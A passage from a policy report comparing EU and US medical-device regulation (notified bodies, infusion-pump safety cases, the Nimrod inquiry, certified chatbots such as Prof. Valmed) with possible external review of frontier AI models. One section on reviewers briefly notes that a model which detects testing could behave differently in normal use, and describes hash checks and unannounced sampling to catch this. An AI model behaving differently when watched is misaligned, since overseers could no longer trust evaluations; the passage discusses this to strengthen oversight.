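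The Parliament's public health committee voted on its position on 3 December 2026. The position largely keeps the Commission's proposal, with some changes, according to *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* from RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulatory affairs. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a final text.

The TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing companies, criticised the committee on the same day for missing a chance to improve patient safety. It warned that fewer independent checks, along with exemptions from the AI Act, could create new risks for patients. Its members, including TÜV Rheinland, earn money from those checks.

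Manufacturers have the opposite interest. RAPS's *MedTech Europe welcomes IVDR proposals, calls for strengthening of some changes* reports that the industry's trade association broadly supports the changes to the regulation on diagnostic tests and wants some of them to go further. In the consultation before the proposal, the European Commission counted 427 submissions, of which 260 came from companies and business associations, five from notified bodies and one from a consumer organisation. Respondents of all kinds wanted to keep safety standards high, but because industry sent most of the submissions, the consultation is better evidence of the rules' costs than of the harm they prevent.

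### Possible reviewers for a frontier model

Frontier developers do not need a notified body's certificate, or anything like it, to release a model in the EU or the United States. Several organisations could do part of a notified body's work.

The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, has the strongest powers. Under the AI Act it can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. A notified body can withdraw its certificate but must leave recalls to the authorities. But the AI Office mostly acts after release, because developers do not need its approval first. In this it is more like the French agency in the PIP case than a notified body, though it has better access to the product.

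Government institutes have more experience testing models for dangerous capabilities. The UK government set up its AI Security Institute without legal power to demand a model or block its release, so the institute depends on agreements with developers for access. Private evaluators such as METR, an American non-profit, also need the developer's cooperation. Voluntary access can be extensive, and a developer that wants honest advice has good reason to grant it. But a developer under commercial pressure can shorten the testing period or withhold a version of the model, and an evaluator that complains publicly may not be invited back.

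Illinois has gone furthest towards a system like the EU's notified bodies. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits begin in 2028, and each will resemble a notified body's surveillance visit more than its review of a class III file, because a developer may release several models between audits. TÜV Rheinland's 13 audits at PIP show how little such visits can reveal if auditors examine only procedures. Illinois auditors will need access to the models and internal records, as well as the developer's account of how it manages risk.

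The number of reviewers is less of a problem for frontier AI than for devices. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, so a single well-staffed organisation could know all of them, whereas 51 notified bodies handle thousands of device manufacturers. Expertise is scarcer, and developers often want to hire the same people who can judge whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon or whether its safeguards would survive a determined attack. Reviews would also have to be quick, because a model may have a successor within months.

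Some of the checks that PIP escaped would be easier to do on a model than on an implant. A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different code. A reviewer could use one to confirm that the model on the developer's servers is the one it tested. The reviewer could also compare the developer's logs of test runs with the results in the technical file, much as an inspector compares gel purchases with finished implants. If the logs showed 40 runs of a test and the file reported 12, the developer would have to explain the other 28.

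A matching hash would not show that the model's safeguards were the same, because filters and instructions sit outside the model and developers can change them at any time. To check these, a reviewer could borrow the MDR's practice of taking samples from the market. It could open an ordinary account under another name and try the attacks that failed during the official test. It would have to do this unannounced and repeat it after updates. Even then, a model that detected the test could behave differently in normal use.

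These reviewers could split the work. For example, a private auditor could check records and procedures, a government institute could test the model, and the AI Office could order a withdrawal. They would also have to share their findings. An auditor who noticed missing test runs would need to tell the institute before it relied on the developer's results, and both would need to see reports of incidents after release.

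## Safety cases required by regulators: infusion pumps and the Nimrod aircraft

Since 2014 the FDA has asked companies to include a safety case in the standard submission they make to sell a new or modified infusion pump, a machine that delivers drugs or other fluids into a patient at a controlled rate. England's National Health Service (NHS) requires a similar document for health software. The British armed forces had a safety case for the Nimrod aircraft, and an official inquiry concluded that a competent one would have prevented an accident that killed 14 people.

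### Why the FDA wanted an argument

Between 2005 and 2009, the FDA received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving infusion pumps, and manufacturers carried out 87 recalls. Fourteen of those recalls involved pumps with a reasonable probability of causing serious harm or death. Occupational Health & Safety's *FDA Launches Initiative to Reduce Infusion Pump Risks* (2010) states that the reports included more than 500 deaths, although a report does not prove that the pump was the cause. In its *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative*, the FDA traces many of the problems to design and engineering, across several manufacturers, and concedes that dealing with failures case by case had not worked.

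These infusion pumps reach the American market through the 510(k) procedure, which requires the manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. But the FDA expected most new pumps to differ from their predecessors in software, materials or design, and a comparison with an old pump reveals little about faults that only the new one has. The FDA's *Safety Assurance Case* (2014) mentions a trial of safety cases, after which the agency recommended them in its *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014). The guidance is not binding, and manufacturers may choose their own layout.

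The case begins with a claim that the pump is safe for its intended users and conditions of use. The manufacturer then has to address four hazards: delivery errors (too much, too little or too late), the wrong drug, contamination, and injuries such as burns or electric shock. The FDA offers eight tables of possible causes, from kinked tubes and flat batteries to pets that damage the pump. For each cause, the manufacturer argues that its controls are adequate and supplies evidence, such as test data, analysis or expert opinion. The FDA expects a fuller argument for a pump that is riskier, more complex or less familiar.

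Under the FDA's scheme, manufacturers build a single argument from material that an EU technical file spreads over separate headings, so they have to explain how each test supports the claim that the pump is safe.

### One branch of a pump's safety case

Over-infusion, in which the patient receives too much of a drug, is one of the delivery errors. The FDA's tables include a nurse who accidentally strikes a key twice. For an invented pump that delivers a painkiller on hospital wards, at no more than 20 millilitres an hour, that branch of the case might look like this:

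| Part of the case | Entry |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The pump is adequately safe for giving this painkiller to adults on hospital wards |
| Hazard | Delivery error: the patient receives too much |
| Cause | A nurse strikes a key twice and enters 55 millilitres an hour instead of 5 |
| Smaller claim | A double strike does not lead to a harmful overdose |
| Argument | The software ignores a second press of the same key within a fifth of a second. If a double strike still gets through, the pump refuses any rate above 20 |
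| Evidence | 10,000 double presses on new and worn keypads; tests of the limit at every rate from 21 to 999; a trial in which 30 nurses program the pump |

The first control creates a risk of under-delivery, because a nurse who wants 11 millilitres an hour and types quickly may get 1. The company has to address that hazard too.

The second control stops an entry of 55 but doesn't catch every double strike. If the nurse wants 1 and accidentally enters 11, the pump accepts it because 11 is below the limit, and the patient receives the drug at eleven times the intended rate. Every test of the limit could pass without revealing this problem. A reviewer is more likely to notice it if the company has written down why it thinks the limit is enough.

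A full case would need similar branches for the other causes of over-infusion that the FDA lists. A valve may break, for example, or someone may hang the pump so far above the patient that gravity draws the drug through. A nurse may also enter the wrong concentration, in which case the pump delivers the right volume of a drug that is too strong.

### What the FDA's reviewers learned

The FDA gives advice based on safety cases its staff had reviewed. It recommends a separate argument, often called a "confidence case", that the hazard analysis is complete. For the painkiller pump, the company might show that its team had searched complaints and recalls involving similar pumps, as well as the FDA's tables. Complex pumps may also need separate arguments for software, reliability and human error.

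Manufacturers should justify their criteria for accepting a control, and trace every hazardous situation to at least one control that they have tested in the final design. The FDA also suggests an executive summary for cases in an unusual format, to help reviewers navigate them. Its reviewers compare the arguments with data from pumps already in use, and it encourages manufacturers to do the same before they submit. For instance, if hospitals had reported elevenfold overdoses from pumps with a similar keypad, the manufacturer would have to explain why its own pump was different.

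According to the FDA, manufacturers benefited from discussing their safety cases with the agency early on. It advises them to develop the case alongside the pump, since changing a finished design can cost more. This is the FDA's own account from 2014, so it cannot show whether pumps became safer afterwards.

### Safety cases for health software in England

In England, manufacturers of health software must follow DCB0129, a clinical safety standard with legal force under the Health and Social Care Act 2012. They keep a log of the hazards they have identified and how they have dealt with them, and write a clinical safety case report arguing that the product is safe for patients. A clinician trained in digital safety must carry out the assessment. A companion standard, DCB0160, requires each hospital or other organisation to assess the software again for its own setting. The same division of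 work could suit a frontier model that many companies build into their own products.

Some of this software is also a medical device, so the manufacturer also keeps a risk management file under ISO 14971. The NHS's *DCB standards vs ISO 14971* explains that DCB0129 covers only clinical risk to patients, while the ISO file also covers risks to users and the environment. Manufacturers may keep the ISO file confidential as long as they tell users about the residual risks, but the NHS requires them to share the safety case report with the organisation that deploys the software.

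Compliance with the two standards is poor. *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, 2025) is based on freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations about their software. The replies covered 14,747 deployments, counting a product once for each organisation that used it. Of the deployments for which organisations gave information on safety documents, 17.3 per cent had reports under both standards and 70.1 per cent had neither. Thirteen organisations said all their software had both reports.

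A hospital without the report cannot check the manufacturer's assumptions against its own wards. The software may still be safe, and some hospitals may have lost track of documents that the manufacturer still holds. BMJ Group reported in August 2026, when it announced a follow-up study, that nobody routinely monitors or enforces compliance. The NHS has been reviewing both standards, and its consultation closed on 11 September 2026, according to its *Clinical Risk Management*.

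The FDA reads a pump's safety case before the pump goes on sale. In England, the hospital that wants to use the software is responsible for checking that the documents exist, and it may have bought the software to solve an urgent problem.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230 caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Enemy fire played no part, according to *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017). Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who later became a judge, led the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

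Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and ignited on a hot-air duct. Engineers had introduced design flaws at three stages, when they fitted the original duct in about 1969, added another in about 1979 and installed permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

The Nimrod's safety case should have revealed these flaws. It took nearly four years, from April 2001 to March 2005, and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, did the first two phases. A Ministry of Defence project team did the third, and the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser.

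The safety case listed the fire risk from the duct as Hazard H73. BAE Systems had not assessed it properly and left it marked "Open" and "Unclassified". BAE left 40 per cent of all hazards open and 30 per cent unclassified, and at handover meetings in 2004 it deliberately did not tell its customer how many hazards it had left that way. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports. The project team then rated H73 "Tolerable".

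In November 2004, before they had finished the safety case, a duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

He found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* highlights his description of the safety case as an "archaeological" exercise, in which staff collected old design documents instead of analysing the aircraft afresh. A frontier developer could make a similar mistake by treating the absence of a catastrophe with earlier models as evidence that the next model is safe.

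Financial pressure also mattered. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, a chapter of the review, describes how the ministry's logistics organisation had to cut costs by 20 per cent in about five years while the armed forces were fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan. Managers gave less attention to whether aircraft were fit to fly. The head of the Nimrod team said he felt "abandoned" after the ministry removed a level of supervision above him.

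Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases. He recommended that the ministry write them itself, make them shorter and more relevant, and call them "Risk Cases", so that their authors would start from the risks.

### The confirmation-bias objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks even well-prepared safety cases are prone to confirmation bias. People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence against it. Reviewers have the same bias, so she expects arguments written for each product to work less well than fixed rules based on past accidents. She set out her objections in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011), after advising the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, and later summarised them on an engineers' mailing list (Leveson, 2014).

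Leveson also doubts that regulators can find enough people to judge the arguments. Norway had about 100 specialists for 105 offshore oil and gas installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500. She adds that some American companies favoured safety cases because they hoped to escape strict procedures. Frontier AI developers would have the same reason to prefer a flexible format.

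Leveson's evidence on accidents is weaker. She points out that civil aviation has an excellent record and relies on prescriptive rules, but aviation differs from oil drilling in many other ways. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Peter Wilkinson found that published data, including figures from the North Sea, did not support one of her claims about offshore oil and gas. He also thought she had given too much space to the Nimrod. Supporters of safety cases have little evidence of their own, as Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work in the field, acknowledged in 2020.

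Andrew Rae, then at the University of York, replied to Leveson on the mailing list that prescriptive rules still require judgement, because somebody has to decide whether a rule suits the product. He thought safety cases should work better than prescription if people wrote them properly, but he was not convinced that any industry consistently did, except possibly rail. He compared safety cases to a car that is very safe below 40 miles an hour but that everyone drives at 50, and wrote that at some point he would have to stop calling such a car safe.

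### Building challenge into the case

Another reply is to accept the objection and change how people write the case. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) proposes that writers stop after each step of the argument, look for reasons it might be wrong, and address them in the case before continuing.

He distinguishes evidence that a claim is false from evidence that the argument for it is weak. If a hospital reported that the painkiller pump had delivered 55 millilitres an hour after a double strike, the claim about double strikes would be false. Discovering that the pump accepts 11 in place of 1 would show that the limit does not support the claim, even if the software had so far caught every double strike. The company would then have to improve the pump and revise the argument. It could, for example, make the nurse retype any rate that contains a repeated digit.

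Hawkins also separates the argument about risk from the argument about confidence. The risk argument covers only what could cause or prevent harm, such as the limit on the pump's rate. The confidence argument covers the reasons to trust the evidence, such as the accuracy of the test equipment and the competence of the testers. Cases that mix the two tend to be long and rambling, which makes the main risks hard to find. The FDA's advice to argue separately that the hazard analysis is complete follows the same idea.

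Independent reviewers then examine the case, several times during development if necessary. Their independence achieves little if they do not read the documents, as at QinetiQ, and even careful experts can miss things. A contributor to the same *NYTimes* discussion described a new air traffic control standard that many American and European experts had helped write or check. The analysis behind it still left out important cases and used probabilities "pulled from thin air". *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that a safety case free of this bias may be impossible.

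A recorded challenge at least gives a later reader something to check. Researchers could test whether it makes reviewers better at finding faults. Rae suggested experiments on whether an explicit argument helps reviewers spot weaknesses, and on how easily someone can persuade them in advance that a system is safe. For example, one group could receive a pump's file with a hidden fault, and another could receive the same file with a written argument and a list of challenges.

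### What a prescribed list would have caught

If the Nimrod safety case had been required to give every hazard a rating, a control and supporting evidence, anyone who opened the file would have seen that H73 was unfinished. BAE Systems would have found it harder to pass off the work as complete. The FDA's reviewers effectively add a section on incidents in service when they check a case against data from use. A compulsory section of this kind might also have alerted the Nimrod project team to the ruptured duct of November 2004.

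But the team did eventually rate H73 "Tolerable", which was wrong. A reviewer checking the safety case against a list of required contents would have accepted that rating as readily as the correct one. To catch the error, someone had to ask why a hot duct near a possible fuel leak was tolerable, and reject 30 years of flying as the reason.

A list that relies on technical standards also leaves out the reasoning behind them. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* points out that standards committees generally do not record their safety argument, so the manufacturer of a new kind of product cannot check whether that argument still applies.

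The FDA combined a list with an argument. Its list is unusually useful because it names causes of harm as well as documents. A manufacturer who had never thought about double key strikes would find them in the FDA's tables. The agency could write those tables because it had tens of thousands of reports of pumps that had gone wrong.

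## Language models certified as medical devices

The FDA could list the ways infusion pumps harm patients because all pumps do much the same job. A language model can do thousands of jobs, and nobody could write such a list for all of them. A few companies have nevertheless obtained MDR certificates for products built on language models, by declaring a purpose much narrower than what the underlying model can do.

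### What Prof. Valmed is for

Prof. Valmed is a subscription chatbot that answers doctors' medical questions. In February 2025 Stephen Gilbert, a professor of medical device regulation, told VDE (2025), a German technology organisation, that he knew of no approved device based on a language model. Two months later, VDE's *Medical co-pilot* (2025) announced that a notified body had certified Prof. Valmed in class IIb. VDE has an interest in the product because its staff helped prepare the technical documentation and a testing centre it co-founded built the software.

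iatroX's *Prof. Valmed after the CE mark* summarises the instructions for use, in which the company states the software's intended purpose. The software gives doctors and other medical staff recommendations for diagnosing, treating or monitoring human diseases. Users must have medical training and must not base a decision on its answers alone. The company warns that the software uses a limited set of guidelines and that recommendations may differ between countries. In its terms of use, the company adds that the software does not generate recommendations for specific patients. iatroX runs a rival service, so it has a reason to emphasise these limits, but it also credits regulation with making the company state them clearly.

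The company also restricts where the answers come from. The software searches a database of medical sources that the company has vetted, and the language model then writes an answer from the results, with references, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. In a test by neurologists in Düsseldorf, Prof. Valmed refused three questions, all about diagnosing brain death, and the neurologists suspected a deliberate safety restriction.

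Even so, "human diseases" is a broad subject. The dose app in the earlier example handles a single drug, whereas a doctor can ask Prof. Valmed about anything from eczema to a stroke. The company limited the users, the sources and the role of the answers much more than the subject. Those limits may also explain why Rule 11 did not put the product in class III, even though a wrong decision about a stroke can be fatal.

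Later certificates cover smaller tasks. Tandem Health's Coding Assistant, which suggests diagnosis and procedure codes after a consultation, received class IIa certification in February 2026. Tandem Health's *Tandems Coding Assistant is now MDR Class IIa certified* calls it the second product based on a language model to be certified in class II. The company's note-writing tool followed, according to *Tandem’s AI Scribe is the first in Europe to reach EU MDR*.

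### The published evidence

The tests that led to Prof. Valmed's certificate were not public when Kirschner, Epping and colleagues (2026) reported the Düsseldorf test in *Evaluating the First CE‐Marked LLM‐Based Chatbot for Evidence‐Based Neurology*. In June 2025 they had asked the product 130 questions, four times each, and compared its answers with American neurology guidelines. They rated 99 questions as answered correctly, 19 inaccurately and 9 wrongly. A "wrong" rating could mean that the answer was potentially dangerous. Prof. Valmed did significantly better than eight of the 16 other models or set-ups the group had tested earlier, and significantly worse than one, a reasoning model that could search only two neurology websites.

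*Diagnostic performance of Prof. Valmed, ChatGPT-5 Thinking, and OpenEvidence in rheumatology* (Kremer, Langballe and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results. Each system received descriptions of 60 patients. Prof. Valmed put the right diagnosis first for 14, ChatGPT-5 Thinking for 16, and OpenEvidence, a free medical chatbot, for 21. No difference between any two systems was statistically significant, though 60 cases are too few to detect a small one. Prof. Valmed also often cited sources that seemed unrelated to the question, so a vetted database does not guarantee relevant references.

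Both groups tested versions from the summer of 2025, and the ranking may have changed since. Neither concluded that the certificate was worthless. Kremer and colleagues point out that certification is meant to make a product safe and reliable through risk management and traceability, not to get it the highest score.

The tests also did not include doctors, although the intended purpose relies on them as a safeguard. Nine wrong answers in 130 is about 7 per cent. If doctors noticed two thirds of them, a wrong answer would still go unnoticed in about one question in 43. Nobody has published the share that doctors actually notice when using Prof. Valmed, and it may fall over time. *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, from the UK's medicines and devices regulator (MHRA), describes a February 2026 workshop where participants worried that doctors who find a tool accurate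 will stop checking it. A certificate that relies on human checking therefore needs evidence that people keep checking after the first few months.

### What the narrower purpose settles

In *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine*, Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt argue that general-purpose models disrupt the MDR's order of work, in which the manufacturer first defines the intended use and then bases the risk analysis on it. The table compares what the makers of Prof. Valmed and of a general chatbot could write at the first step. The entries on the comparator and acceptable error are illustrative because the real file is confidential.

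| | Prof. Valmed | A general chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | People whom a trained user is diagnosing or treating | Anyone, including people who have not seen a doctor |
| User | Staff with medical training | Anyone |
| Comparator | The guideline the doctor would otherwise look up | A doctor, a search engine or nothing, depending on the user |
| Acceptable error | A maximum rate of wrong answers, assuming that a trained user checks them | No single rate, since a mistake that a doctor would spot could mislead a parent |

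The Düsseldorf neurologists could score the answers because they knew from the declared purpose which questions were fair and what a right answer looked like. Without it, they would have had to decide both themselves.

A narrower purpose does not explain the underlying model. Kirschner and colleagues describe that model as undisclosed, although public information points to a version of GPT-4. They did not know what was in its training data, so they could not rule out that the data included their questions, which were public. A company that builds on someone else's model can answer BSI's questions about data for its own database, but for the model it has to rely on what the developer discloses.

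The same gap appears in IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from an international forum of device regulators. The draft divides a device's life into eight steps, from planning to withdrawal. It says manufacturers should start from a well-understood purpose and ask whether AI is the right tool for it. They should then set acceptance criteria, collect data that represent the intended patients, and keep track of training data and model versions. IMDRF lists changes to another company's general-purpose model among the risks, since they can make a device perform worse even if its manufacturer changes nothing. It also warns that generative AI may need further measures, which the draft does not fully cover. A frontier developer could follow most of the steps but would get stuck at the first, because it requires a well-understood purpose,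 and the acceptance criteria and choice of data depend on that purpose.

The FDA has suggested a partial remedy for the missing information. Its August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, proposes a voluntary "master file", in which the developer of a foundation model would give the agency information about the model. Device manufacturers could then refer to the file in their own applications, with the developer's permission (Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). A lawyer quoted in Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026) compares this to a drug in a gel capsule, whose maker may not want to share its recipe with the drug company even though the FDA needs to know it. Submitting a file would not authorise the model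 for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), and a developer with unfavourable information about its model could choose not to submit one.

### Chatbots without a declared medical purpose

A doctor can ask either Prof. Valmed or a general chatbot how to treat a dangerously high potassium level, and may get equally good answers. Only Prof. Valmed needs a device file, because the general chatbot's provider disclaims any medical purpose. Prof. Valmed is for people with medical training, so patients, who are less able to spot a mistake, have only the general chatbot, which no notified body has examined.

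In *Nature Medicine* in June 2023, Gilbert and colleagues argued that chatbots based on large language models require approval as medical devices. *New regulatory thinking is needed for AI-based personalised drug and cell therapies* sets out the legal reasoning. A tool is a medical device if its provider claims a medical function for it and it uses an algorithm to give disease-specific advice relevant to diagnosis or therapy. On that reasoning, some chatbots that claim to advise patients are probably on the EU market illegally. The rules are harder to apply to a provider that claims no medical function.

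Participants in the MHRA workshop wanted to close that gap. They thought a disclaimer was not enough if a chatbot tells a user "You have this disease", and that the product's function and risk should determine whether it is a device. They were less concerned about "You may have this disease", which leaves the decision to the user. I think this distinction is weak, because a developer could train its model to write "may" in every answer without making anyone safer.

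One of the workshop's cases shows how odd the present boundary is. Numan, a healthcare company, treats its AI health coach as a wellness product and was planning to have it explain customers' blood test results. Participants thought interpreting a person's own medical data could turn the coach into a medical device, yet anyone can already paste the same results into a general chatbot and ask what they mean.

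The EU's highest court has since considered the definition of a medical device in a case about hospital wristbands. According to Cuatrecasas' *Is my product a medical device?* (2026), the judgment of 2 July 2026 deals with both the intended purpose and the requirement that the product objectively performs one of the medical functions listed in the MDR. A chatbot that interprets a blood test might well meet the functional requirement, but that alone would not give it the medical purpose its provider has declined to declare.

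The main objection to Gilbert and colleagues is that a device that answers anything, based on any input and for any purpose, would be very hard to get approved. One of them makes this point himself in the podcast notes *Large Language Model based Chatbots and Medical Regulation*. Requiring general chatbots to be certified could therefore amount to banning them from giving health advice. Some people would welcome that, including the workshop participants, who recommended that unregulated models stop giving medical advice. But a ban would also affect people who use a chatbot to understand a hospital letter or decide whether a symptom is worth an appointment.

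Kirschner and colleagues also question which of these queries now call for a certified, more expensive product, since people used to type many of them into Google. Strict rules for certified products can also backfire. If a manufacturer blocks every question outside the declared purpose, as the workshop participants suggested, users may go to a general chatbot that doesn't block them. That is a good reason to regulate the two kinds of product more similarly, but this could mean either loosening the rules for certified products or tightening them for general chatbots.

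### American and British regulators in late 2026

Neither the FDA nor the MHRA has decided to regulate general chatbots as devices. The FDA's discussion paper is not draft guidance, and comments closed on 19 October. Covington notes that the FDA did not settle which functions of generative AI count as devices. The FDA did say that manufacturers must evaluate the finished device, and that evaluating the foundation model alone would not be enough. In September, MedTech Dive reported that no device on the American market used generative AI in a regulated way.

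The FDA's proposed risk scale has two axes, the harm a wrong output could cause and how independently the software acts. The second axis runs from giving information, to recommending an action, to taking one without supervision. It would also work outside medicine. In any industry, an AI model that only suggests a change to a company's servers is easier to stop than one that makes the change.

The FDA suggests testing these devices with a "competency assessment" loosely modelled on how doctors train and qualify. The manufacturer would run the product through standard test questions and then check it in clinical conditions. The approach is attractive for a product with many uses because a medical licence also covers much more than the exams test. Examiners can rely on a sample because people who pass tend to have good sense and know when to ask for help. A language model can pass a hard exam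 and still fail on an easy question, so a sample of its answers is weaker evidence about the rest.

Adrienne Lenz, a device regulation expert at an American law firm, writes in *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) that acceptance criteria should follow from a product's design requirements. She says the FDA does not discuss how a manufacturer should write those requirements for software with such varied outputs, and she thinks that question should arguably come before any discussion of risk or testing. The question is harder for frontier developers, because their models have more possible outputs and no clinical purpose to narrow them down.

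In Britain, the MHRA says its workshop report is a summary of the discussion and not policy. It has set up a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to recommend rules. Draft regulations would bring British device law closer to the MDR, and Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) gives December 2026 as the expected adoption date. British and American officials discussed rules better suited to generative AI at a conference in October, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

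### Three substitutes for an intended purpose

A frontier developer has the same problem as the provider of a general chatbot, but with more serious harms. It could try to solve the problem with a list of permitted uses, a file for each deployment or a file for each hazard. Two example requests help to compare these options. In the first, a man with chest pain asks whether he can wait until morning. In the second, someone who says he maintains the software that runs a town's water pumps asks for help finding security flaws in it.

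Listing permitted uses is closest to what device manufacturers do. Noteless, which makes software for writing medical notes, gives each of the software's two main functions its own intended purpose in its *Medical Device Regulatory Information (IFU)*. A frontier developer could list programming, translation and tutoring, test the model on each, and block everything else. If health advice were not on the list, the model would tell the man with chest pain to call a doctor or an ambulance. But it would still help with the water pumps, because finding flaws in software is an ordinary part of programming. The list restricts requests only by subject, and the danger often depends on who is asking and why. The list also removes much of what makes the model valuable. To avoid this, a developer would write entries so broad that they excluded almost nothing, and the tester would have the same problem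 as before.

If each deployment has its own file, the company that builds the product on the model writes it, as Prof. Valmed's maker did and as the FDA expects. This works well for risks that depend on the product, such as mishandling a patient's chest pain. A company that sells a triage tool to hospitals knows who its users are, can compare the tool with nurses, and can set a limit on the number of heart attacks it misses. The arrangement is less suited to the risk that a model helps someone attack the pumps in a water supply. If 500 companies built programming tools on the same model, each would have to assess that risk while knowing less about the model than its developer does. A compulsory version of the FDA's master file would spare them the repetition, but somebody would still have to judge its contents. Deployment files would also not cover the model while only the developer's staff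 were using it.

The developer could instead write a file for each serious hazard, such as a cyberattack on a town's infrastructure, and argue that the risk is acceptable however people use the model. The four entries in the table would then change. The people at risk are the town's residents, the user is an attacker with a given level of skill, the comparator is the same attacker without the model, and the acceptable error becomes a limit on how much the model may add to the risk. A tester could check this limit, for instance, by giving two groups of programmers the same practice target, letting only one group use the model, and comparing how far each group gets.

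But a hazard file has no natural section for benefits. The man who asked about the water pumps may really maintain them, and the flaw he finds may be one that an attacker would otherwise have used. A reviewer with only the cyberattack file would see the risk but not these benefits, and might demand safeguards that hurt defenders more than attackers. The approach also covers only the hazards somebody thought to list. It suits rare, severe harms better than common mistakes, because a developer could never finish writing a file for every kind of bad advice.

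The hazard file seems the best choice for the model itself, with deployment files for products whose use is known. Each kind of file would cover what the other handles worst, and the company with the better information would write it. The man with chest pain would still be unprotected if he asked the developer's own general chatbot, unless regulators treated its health advice as a deployment that needs its own file.

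## The AI Act's annexes and the Model Report for frontier models

The EU's AI Act already treats products separately from the models they are built on. A company that sells an AI system for a high-risk use, such as diagnosing patients or screening job applicants, must compile a technical file much like a medical device's. The developer of a general-purpose model keeps a different set of documents. If the model is among the most capable, the developer must also assess its systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale dangers specific to such models. Developers that have signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice report on those risks in a Safety and Security Model Report.

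### The file for high-risk AI systems

The European Commission's *Annex IV*, part of its online edition of the AI Act, lists the nine points of the high-risk file. Most would be familiar to a device manufacturer. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, states the system's intended purpose, describes its design, reports its tests and explains how it manages risk. The provider also lists the harmonised standards it applied, or describes the solutions it used instead, and includes a plan for monitoring the system after sale, which the MDR puts in a separate annex.

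The original dose app multiplies a patient's weight by a fixed amount, which is probably not AI in the legal sense. Suppose the company replaces this formula with a model that predicts the dose from weight, age and blood tests, trained on the records of 20,000 past patients. The company would now also have to explain where the records came from and how it selected and cleaned them. It would have to report accuracy for particular groups, such as patients over 75, as well as overall. It would also have to describe how hospital staff can oversee the model and interpret its answers, and list any changes it already plans, such as retraining every year. The responsible staff would have to sign and date the test reports.

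The provider must also explain why its performance metrics suit the system. The company might report that the model's doses differ from the pharmacists' by 3 per cent on average. That average could include a double dose for one patient in 200, so the company would need to report dangerous errors separately. Frontier developers could usefully give the same explanation, because a high score on exam questions about viruses, for example, may be weak evidence of whether a model can help someone in a laboratory.

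Annex IV has no heading for benefits or clinical data. A manufacturer of an AI-based device still has to supply both, because the MDR continues to apply.

### One file for two laws

Article 11 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to prepare the documentation before the system goes on sale and to keep it up to date. Under its second paragraph, if a product already needs a file under another EU law, as medical devices do, the manufacturer compiles a single file with everything both laws require. The maker of the new dose app would add its data descriptions and oversight measures to the file it already gives its notified body.

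The MDCG and the AI Act's board of national representatives explained the overlap in their joint guidance MDCG 2025-6 in June 2025. An AI-based device is high-risk under the AI Act if a notified body has to assess it under the device rules. Prof. Valmed, a class IIb device, would therefore be high-risk. High-risk status under the AI Act does not raise a device's class under the MDR. The guidance encourages manufacturers to add the new requirements to their existing procedures for testing and risk management. The law firm Taylor Wessing gives similar advice and warns against building a separate system for the AI Act.

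Manufacturers had hoped not to face both sets of rules. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) argues that the device rules were already rigorous, and that a second layer would add paperwork and delay without making devices safer. The European Parliament supported the industry, but the member states did not, and their position prevailed in the Digital Omnibus agreement of 7 May 2026. AI-enabled devices therefore remain under the AI Act, while industrial AI received an exemption after pressure from Germany.

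The agreement became law on 27 July 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The high-risk duties will apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned, and to stand-alone systems for uses such as recruitment from 2 December 2027. The amended Act also narrows the definition of a safety component, so a tool that only schedules a scanner's maintenance would not automatically count as high-risk. The Commission may lift individual AI Act requirements where device law has an equivalent, but until it does, manufacturers must meet both.

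The device reform now before the European Parliament would go further. According to Taylor Wessing, the Commission's proposal would make the device rules the main framework and apply the AI Act to devices only to a limited extent. Notified bodies would check AI-specific requirements as part of their ordinary assessment. If the reform takes effect before August 2028, device manufacturers may never have to comply with Annex IV in its present form.

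Lawmakers could add AI to the technical file easily because a high-risk system still has an intended purpose. The accuracy figures, the choice of metrics and the oversight measures all depend on that purpose.

### The documents for general-purpose models

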